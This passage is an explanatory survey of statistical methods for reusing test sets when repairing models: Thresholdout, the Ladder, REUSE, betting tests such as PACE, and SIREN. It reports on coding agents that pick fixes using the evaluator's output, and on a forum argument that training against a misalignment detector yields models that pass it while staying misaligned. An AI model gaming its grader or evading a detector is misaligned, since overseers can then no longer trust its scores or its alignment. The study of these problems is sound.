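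These runs used a threshold of 0.04 and less noise than the proof requires. The proven guarantee requires much more data, about 28 million holdout items per unit of budget for 20 questions, a two-point margin and 95% confidence. Even with a budget of one, collecting fresh sets would take fewer items until the team had asked about 3,000 questions. The constants in the proof are loose, so Thresholdout probably works with far less data in practice, as it did here, but a team using it that way is relying on experiments rather than on the theorem.

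SparseValidate, a simpler procedure from the same researchers, gives only yes-or-no answers. A team could ask whether a version's inspection score exceeds its hidden score by more than four points, and agree to stop after a set number of yes answers. If it tests 20 versions and allows two yes answers, it could end up testing at most 1,350 different models. By the union bound, about 13,600 hidden items are then enough to keep every hidden score within two points of population accuracy, with 95% confidence. Some teams could realistically collect that many items, but they would learn only whether each version exceeded the four-point gap, not how accurate it was.

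### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where contestants mainly want to know the best score so far. The Ladder displays a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if that score beats the one on display by more than the step. Otherwise it keeps displaying the old score. The table shows five submissions on 500 items with a step of one point.

| Submission | Measured accuracy | Score needed | Score shown |
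|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | – | 80% |
| 2 | 80.8% | above 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.4% | above 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 79.2% | above 82% | 81% |
| 5 | 82.2% | above 82% | 82% |

Submission 2 got two more items right than submission 1, which could easily be luck, and the Ladder hides the difference. But it also hides that submission 4 got 11 fewer items right than submission 3, so a team repairing a model would see only that the score hadn't improved.

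With a one-point step, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many models the team submits. The entire history therefore fits into a short list of the rounds in which the score rose and the new values. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories and apply the union bound. For *k* submissions and *n* items, a suitable step keeps the error in the best score to the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

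They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even for models fixed in advance.

With 10,000 items and the best step size, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the error is at most about 15 points after 100 submissions and 17 after 10,000. If the team sees every exact score, the bound is about 22 points after 100 submissions and useless after 10,000. The Ladder has a clear advantage when there are many submissions, but a 15-point margin is too wide to help a team looking for a three-point gain.

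It has performed better in practice than its worst-case bound. Blum and Hardt wrote a version that automatically sets its step to one standard error of the paired difference between the new model and the current best, which would be about 1.5 points in the original 500-item example. Under the boosting attack on 4,000 labels, this version produced no more error than picking the best of the random submissions would. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Among the top ten, two submissions swapped places in the private ranking and three changed places in the public one.

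### When there are several scores

Teams that repair models often want a separate score for each kind of failure, which weakens the Ladder's protection. A model that doesn't improve the average can still set a record in one category, such as long documents or questions about dates, and each record reveals something about the hidden items.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that for a fixed number of criteria and margin of error, the number of test items needed grows with log *k*, as it does for models listed in advance. If users can weight the criteria however they like, the number of test items needed grows with √*k* once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log *k*. This is true even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is best under each weighting.

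They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using stored results. Each submission was a random rule that assigned each question to one of two language models. As in the boosting attack, the attacker kept the rules that seemed to do well and combined them by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

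The table shows how often the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, in 250 trials per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Overall records only | Task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The final entry did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial, so any first place it took on the test set was false. Requiring a clear improvement helped mainly when there was only one score. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8% with overall scores, but only from 93% to 67% with task-by-task scores.

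The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than most repair loops make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. They propose a Frontier Ladder, which releases a set of scores only if it clearly improves on the best result under some weighting. A repair team can get much of the benefit more simply by using the hidden set only for the overall score and measuring each kind of failure on the inspection set.

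### What no procedure can guarantee

If a team fixes its questions in advance, the number it can ask grows exponentially with the size of the test set. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient procedure can reliably answer more than about *n*³ adaptive questions from *n* items. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about *n*², which is close to what known efficient methods achieve.

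The proofs describe an attacker who knows the population but not which items are in the hidden set. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the attacker asks roughly *n*² questions designed so that accurate answers will identify one hidden item. The design comes from fingerprinting codes, which companies can use to trace a pirated film to the customer who leaked it. The attacker repeats this until it has recovered nearly all the items, then asks a question on which those items don't represent the population.

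For 500 items, *n*² is 250,000. No repair team asks that many questions or knows the population that well. The theorems also assume that standard cryptography is secure and that each item contains enough detail. They rule out an efficient procedure that works for every analyst and every dataset, but they don't show that an ordinary repair loop must overfit.

Extra assumptions about the data can remove the barrier. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives an efficient method whose data requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of questions. It works when the data is not too concentrated compared with a known distribution, for example when a simulator generates the inputs and only the labels are unknown. But the requirement also grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the margin of error. For a margin of two percentage points, that factor alone is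 6.25 million.

A team can lower its risk of overfitting without any special algorithm by testing repairs in batches. Blum and Hardt cite a result that *r* rounds of tests on *k* models can keep the error to the order of √(*r* log *k*/*n*). Ten repairs written before any of them is tested count as one round. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) notes that an analyst who knows the number of rounds can calculate a limit on the error in advance. Testing twenty repairs in two batches of ten therefore carries less risk of overfitting than testing them one after another, but it gives the team fewer chances to learn from its results.

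### Why reading one failure breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the team learns about the hidden items only through the procedure's answers. Showing someone a single failed item breaks that assumption. If a different item had been in its place, the person would have read different text, so showing the item isn't differentially private for any value of ε.

A repair that fits one question in 500 does little direct harm, since it raises the score by only 0.2 points. But the possible harm grows with every failure the team reads, and adding noise to later scores will not undo it.

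Removing the items that someone has read inflates the score if they were all failures. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 items right, or 80%, and the team reads 50 of its failures and takes them out of the test set. The same model now gets 400 of 450 right, or 88.9%. To avoid this, the team has to choose which items to read and remove at random, before it knows which ones the model will fail.

Limited feedback can therefore protect the hidden set only if the failures people read come from a separate inspection set. The safest option is to return no feedback from the hidden set. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tests its agents on the same held-out tasks at several checkpoints, but doesn't use the results or the records of the agents' steps on those tasks in later updates.

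### Hiding the evaluator from an agent

Some automated systems also receive test feedback when they choose among their own outputs. For example, an AI agent that fixes software bugs often writes several possible fixes and chooses one. If it can see the output of the evaluator (the program or language model that grades the fixes) while choosing, it may pick the fix with the highest grade.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditRepairBench*, looked for this in 60 systems. They changed the evaluator while keeping the agents and tasks the same, then studied seven changes in the top three places. Four involved agents whose selection step used information from the evaluator, such as its written reasons or its verdict. They then blocked that information without changing the final grading. In those four cases, the agents' rankings moved 3.2 to 4.5 fewer places when the evaluator changed. In the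 other three, the reduction was 0.6 to 1.1 places.

They also wrote small patches, of 18 to 41 lines of code, for six systems. Each patch blocked the specific route through which the evaluator's output reached the selection step. The patches reduced the movement in rankings by an average of 62%, while pass rates fell by less than one point. Blocking a random route in another system reduced the movement by only 7%. Blocking every route reduced it by 44% but lowered the pass rate by 5.1 points, so some of the blocked information was probably useful for finding good fixes. The random-route and every-route results come from one system each.

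The study measures how much rankings depend on the choice of evaluator. It doesn't test the patched agents on new tasks, so it can't show whether their scores had been inflated. The small drop in pass rates could mean that the agents had lost either an unfair advantage or some real help.

### Rejecting a model or training against a detector

A similar question comes up when developers test whether a model is misaligned, meaning it has goals they didn't intend. A 2025 forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that developers can safely use a misalignment detector to reject finished models, but not to train models.

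The post imagines a list of training methods, of which only 10% produce an aligned model. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers try methods from the list at random and throw away every model that fails, then for every 100 models they train:

| | Models | Pass the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 9 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 9 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. On average, developers would have to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

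If they instead penalize the model during training for failing the detector, the chance of getting an aligned model probably stays near 10%. The post assumes that a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass, so training will tend to find that change and leave the model's goals unchanged.

The difference fits the theory of adaptive data analysis. Each rejected model gives the developers one yes-or-no answer, and the next method comes from a list they had already written. Training against the detector repeatedly adjusts the weights using its output. Developers who read what the detector flagged and design their next method around it are somewhere in between. The post acknowledges that real developers learn from validation scores and can overfit to them, but argues that this has been much less of a problem in practice than overfitting in training.

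The 50% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, rejecting the models that fail raises the chance that a passing model is aligned only to 2%. But with two independent detectors as good as the one in the example, 90% of the models that passed both would be aligned.

A commenter objected that the methods may succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will then end up with an aligned one only 10% of the time. If they kept count, they could at least infer from a long run of rejections that probably none of the methods works.

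A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the sharp line between training and validation. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of alignment, so developers have to decide which to train on and which to hold back. The signs they hold back determine how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

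## How can a loop decide which repairs to keep on a reused test set?

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit how far a reported score can differ from the true score, but the main question in a repair loop is whether the latest repair beats the model it would replace. Several recent methods use a statistical test to decide this. The loop adopts the repair only if the observed results would be very unlikely assuming the repair doesn't improve population accuracy. Adopting a repair that doesn't improve population accuracy is called a false promotion.

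A 5% significance test isn't strict enough for a long loop. A loop that tried 200 useless repairs could adopt about ten of them, even if it tested each on fresh items. On a reused set, later repairs may also be fitted to earlier results, so the false-positive rate may no longer be 5%.

### Counting every possible history

REUSE, a procedure from Sun and colleagues, allows for both problems. The person or model that writes the repairs (the proposer) can read any number of failures in an inspection set, but learns only one thing about the hidden set, which is whether REUSE accepted each repair. With one repair per round, it works like this:

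1. The proposer writes a repair.
2. REUSE runs the current and repaired models on the hidden set and counts the items fixed and broken.
3. It calculates how likely that many fixes would be if each changed item were a coin flip.
4. It adopts the repair if this probability is below the round's allowance, and returns only "accept" or "reject".

The allowance comes from a total error budget α, such as 5% for the whole run. In round *t*, after *p* adoptions and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

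$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

By default, half of this goes to the coin-flip test and half to a separate estimate of the smallest gain that the data support.

The guarantee follows from a version of Hardt and Recht's tree of possible models. Once the inspection data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, the next repair depends only on the sequence of accepts and rejects so far. In principle, someone could list every possible sequence and the repair that follows it before looking at the hidden set. None of those repairs depends on the hidden items, so the coin-flip test is valid for each one. With one candidate per round, the tree has only two branches at each step.

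Before round *t*, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ possible histories with *p* adoptions. For example, two adoptions in nine rounds can happen in 36 ways. Multiplying the number of histories by the allowance for each cancels the binomial coefficient and leaves α/[*t*(*t*+1)(*p*+1)(*p*+2)]. Summing 1/[*t*(*t*+1)] over rounds gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1, and summing 1/[(*p*+1)(*p*+2)] over adoptions gives the same series, so the error allowances in the whole tree add up to at most α. With several candidates per round, the powers of *K* account for which candidate won each earlier round and how many are now competing. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the run contains no false promotions, however long it lasts.

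The price is that the test gets stricter over time. If a repair changes the result on a share *d* of the items, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 hidden items, one repair per round, 10% of results changing and a total error of 5%.

| Round | Repairs adopted so far | Allowance | Fixes needed among 100 changed items | Smallest reliably detectable gain |
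|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 80 | 63 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 14,400 | 71 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 0 | 1 in 4,400 | 69 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 2 | 1 in 950,400 | 75 | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 5 | 1 in 4 trillion | 86 | 7.7 points |

A repair with exactly the listed gain would pass roughly 70 to 75% of the time, so "reliably" is slightly too strong. Detecting a three-point gain in round 10 after two adoptions would take about 3,200 items.

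Some tightening is unavoidable, because even accept-or-reject answers reveal something about the hidden items. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who combines a small real improvement with a neutral change that helps on some items and hurts on others. If the test accepts the combination, the neutral change probably suits the hidden set by chance. After enough acceptances, the attacker puts all the accepted neutral changes into one candidate, which scores well without any real advantage. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of similar rules, the bar must rise at a comparable rate to stop this attack. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't show that every rule for right-or-wrong items needs the same increase.

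### An experiment with forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a patch of land from measurements such as elevation and soil type. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings in each of 200 rounds. Every method had 50,000 training items, 20,000 development items and a hidden set of either 2,000 or 10,000 items. The researchers ran each method 30 times at each hidden-set size and measured real gains on another 50,000 items.

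| Rule for adopting a change | False promotions, 2,000 items | Real gain, 2,000 items | False promotions, 10,000 items | Real gain, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if the score rises | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| The same, building on any of the top four models | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
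| 5% divided equally among 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions, while the other methods had false promotion rates of up to 20.7%. Its final models were nearly as good as the best. But the false promotions did little damage. With 2,000 items, the simplest rule made 75 false promotions, yet its final models were as good as those from REUSE, and its hidden-set score overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points.

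The experiment also doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. A rule that ignored adaptive reuse and divided the 5% equally among all the tests made no false promotions either. It gained much less than REUSE with 2,000 items, but REUSE also had the advantage of accumulating changes using the 20,000 development items and testing a model on the hidden set only when the development results looked convincing. In ten similar runs, REUSE used the hidden set about four times per run. A variant that used the hidden set in every round adopted an average of 1.0 change per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 3.2 and 5.9 for the standard version.

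The large development set therefore probably accounts for much of the success, and few teams repairing a language model would have one that large. Covertype is also a table of numbers, and the repairs changed settings rather than fixing failures that someone had read. Sun and colleagues leave tests on coding agents and similar systems to future work.

REUSE can also compute a minimum gain for the whole run by comparing the final model directly with the starting one, using a separate 5% error budget. This minimum averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 items and 5.3 with 10,000, and it was below the real gain in all 60 runs. A team could report this minimum without collecting a separate confirmation set if the hidden set had revealed only the decisions.

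### Testing by betting

REUSE tests every repair on the whole hidden set. Running items one at a time and stopping as soon as the answer is clear could save time, but it would make an ordinary test invalid. If someone checks the p-value after each item and waits for it to fall below 5%, even a useless repair will eventually pass. Anytime-valid tests stay valid however often someone checks them, and betting is a common way to build one.

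The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before seeing each changed item, bets half of the current amount that the item is a fix. A fix multiplies the money by 1.5 and a break multiplies it by 0.5. If the repair is useless, each changed item has at most a 50% chance of being a fix, so the expected multiplier is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% test, the tester adopts the repair when the money reaches 20.

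Eight fixes in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. An ordinary one-sided 5% test needs only five, so the freedom to check at any time has a cost. With *F* fixes, *B* breaks and a stake of λ, the money ends at

$$W = (1+\lambda)^F(1-\lambda)^B.$$

With a stake of one half, the 45 fixes and 15 breaks in the original 500-item example produce about 2,560. The more erratic repair, with 90 fixes and 60 breaks, has the same net gain but ends at 0.006 with that stake, although the money might have reached 20 earlier, depending on the order of the items. A stake of one fifth would end at 20.5 for that repair, just enough to adopt it. With a stake of one half, the money tends to shrink unless more than 63% of changed items are fixes, so the test can miss a real improvement however many items it uses.

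*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this betting test to decide which prompt edits a language model should keep. The main experiments used a stake of one half, reused 40 items to make decisions, and checked the results on 120 separate items. In one set of runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt. A simple rule that kept every edit that raised the score adopted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42% of these adoptions were false. PACE adopted only the removal of the harmful instruction. In other runs, with no planted gain and more random answers, the simple rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run and made the smallest model 4.9 points worse. PACE adopted less than one edit per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

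These results partly reflect the test's inability to detect small gains. On 40 items, the money can reach 20 only if fixes outnumber breaks by at least eight, which is a fifth of the set. The planted instruction lowered the score by 57 to 74 points in the main runs, so removing it passed easily. When a milder instruction lowered the score by 18 points, PACE recovered 14. An ordinary paired test did as well as PACE on the large planted gains. It also adopted almost nothing when there was no gain to find, so it shared PACE's clearest advantage over the simple rule, which was avoiding nearly all false promotions. By stopping early, PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

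PACE doesn't solve adaptive reuse. The bet is fair only if the items didn't influence the repair, and ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing them as an empirical question. PACE's guarantee also covers one repair at a time rather than a whole run. A team could probably combine the betting test with the REUSE allowance. It would reveal only the decisions, hiding even how many items each test used, and adopt a repair only when the money reached 1/δ. In round 10 after two adoptions, that threshold would be 950,400 instead of 20.

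### Auditing one system with new items

Betting allows much more freedom when every item is new. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for groups of cases where a system does badly. The auditor chooses a suspicious group, draws an item from it, bets that the system's accuracy is below a required level, and then labels the answer. The next choice can depend on everything the auditor has seen.

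Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the system is only 70% accurate on a group. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and a right one by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. Ten wrong answers among 20 answers would raise the money to about 147, well above the threshold of 20. In simulations where an ideal auditor already knew the weak group, Zhou and colleagues found that 15 to 25 labels could be enough.

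They also tested a language-model system that extracts 28 kinds of social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on its worst category. An automatic auditor that was not given these figures learned to draw more items from the weak categories.

Reading failures doesn't break this guarantee, because each bet concerns an item whose result the auditor hasn't seen. But each audit covers one fixed system. After a repair, the auditor has to start again with one unit of money and new items, since the repair may be fitted to the old ones. The auditor can use this method to confirm a diagnosed weakness or to look for weaknesses that remain after a repair, but not to measure the repair's average gain.

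The audit can also end in a pass, but only after a set number of items. A pass shows only that this auditor failed to find a weak group. In the simulations, auditors with rigid sampling plans often passed systems that had one.

### Correcting the score after the search

Some teams choose freely during the search and then try to correct the final number. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure called SIREN for this. It starts when the search is over and the team has frozen a shortlist of candidates:

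1. Take a pool of items that the search never used and split it at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on one half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
3. Apply those weights to the candidates' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the margin of error by randomly reweighting the items, allowing for their effect on both the weights and the final scores.

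The researchers tried SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 models and two prompt search methods. The winner's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

That comparison exaggerates the winner's curse because its reference value is the accuracy of a rule that picks a candidate at random using SIREN's weights, rather than the accuracy of the best candidate. The weights were nearly equal in the experiments. A prompt scoring 80% would get a weight of 52.5%, and one scoring 70% would get 47.5%. SIREN's estimate would be too low for a team that plans to deploy only the better prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps include differences between reporting rules as well as estimation error. They use gradual weights partly because their margins of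 error become unreliable when a rule picks a single winner from nearly tied candidates.

SIREN therefore can't make a test set valid again after a repair loop has used it. Its margins of error are large-sample approximations that assume a separate pool and a finished search. If a team looks at the result and then adds new candidates, it needs another pool. If there is only one frozen repair, scoring it once on a confirmation set is simpler.

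### When caution costs more than it saves

A strict rule prevents false promotions but also rejects real improvements. Suppose a useful repair raises accuracy by two points, a harmful one lowers it by one point, and each changes 10% of the results on 500 fresh items. The table shows the average change in population accuracy per repair tried.

| Share of repairs that help | Adopt if the score rises | Adopt only if a 5% test passes |
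|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.18 points | +0.16 points |
| 5% | −0.14 points | +0.03 points |

When 20% of repairs help, about half of the repairs the simple rule adopts don't help, but it still does slightly better than the strict rule, which misses most of the useful repairs. When only 5% help, the simple rule makes the model worse. The two rules perform equally well when about 18% of repairs help.

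This may help explain why the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried didn't improve whole runs. The share of rewrites that helped ranged from 4% to 39% in their loops, so strictness had no consistent advantage. Their smallest sets were also too small for a strict test to work. With 16 items, a 5% test needs at least five fixes and no breaks, which is a gain of 31 points. PACE did better in its runs with a planted harmful instruction because one edit helped a great deal and some others did a lot of harm. With the largest model, PACE gained an average of 74 points and varied little between runs, while the simple rule gained an average of 54 and varied widely. With only five runs, the difference in averages could be chance.

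If nearly all repairs are bad, finding better ones may matter more than using a stricter test. In *Measure Then Revise*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had language models try to improve a customer-service agent using 50 tasks, then tested it on 65 others. The prompt edits and safety checks that the loops selected changed accuracy on new tasks by between −3.0 and +0.2 points. Repairs that added code to control when the agent reasons for longer beat the starting agent in 172 of 180 cases.

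Scoring candidates on more runs can also help, without making the rule stricter. When Sah and colleagues scored candidates on 12 runs per task instead of three, they recovered 22% of the accuracy lost by not picking the best available candidate.

A team can also combine a simple rule with a strict one by adopting small repairs freely using a selection set, then using REUSE to compare the accumulated result with the last version that passed. With 1,000 hidden items, four repairs worth two points each would individually fall short of the 3.2 points needed in round 1, but together they would gain eight points. Even if they changed 40% of the results, the smallest detectable gain would be 6.4 points, so the combined version would probably pass. It could still include a harmful repair, because the test measures only the total gain.

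### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Feedback allowed | Guarantee | Data needed | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation set, used once | None until the repair is final | Unbiased score and gain | About 870 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, if 10% of results change | Testing another repair on it after seeing the result |
| Thresholdout | Inspection scores, with a noisy hidden score when the two disagree | Limited error in each answer until the budget runs out | 10,000 hidden items in its main experiment, millions for the proof | Reading hidden items or seeing exact hidden scores |
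| Ladder | The best score so far, rounded | Limited error in that score | 10,000 items for a worst-case error of about 15 points after 100 submissions | Reading failed items or seeing unrounded scores |
| REUSE | Accept or reject | At least a 95% chance of no false promotions in the whole run | About 3,200 items to detect a 3-point gain in round 10 after two adoptions | Any other information about the hidden set reaching the proposer |
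| PACE | Nothing about the test items before the repair is final | At most a 5% chance of adopting any one useless repair | At least eight changed items, and new items for each repair | Designing a repair from earlier results on the same items |
| Betting audit | Everything about items already labelled | At most a 5% chance of reporting a weak group that doesn't exist | One new label per bet, sometimes only 15 to 25 in total | Betting on items already seen, or changing the system partway |
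| SIREN | Nothing about the evaluation pool until the search ends | An approximate margin of error for a weighted mix of candidates | A separate pool, large enough for the approximation | Adding candidates after seeing the result |
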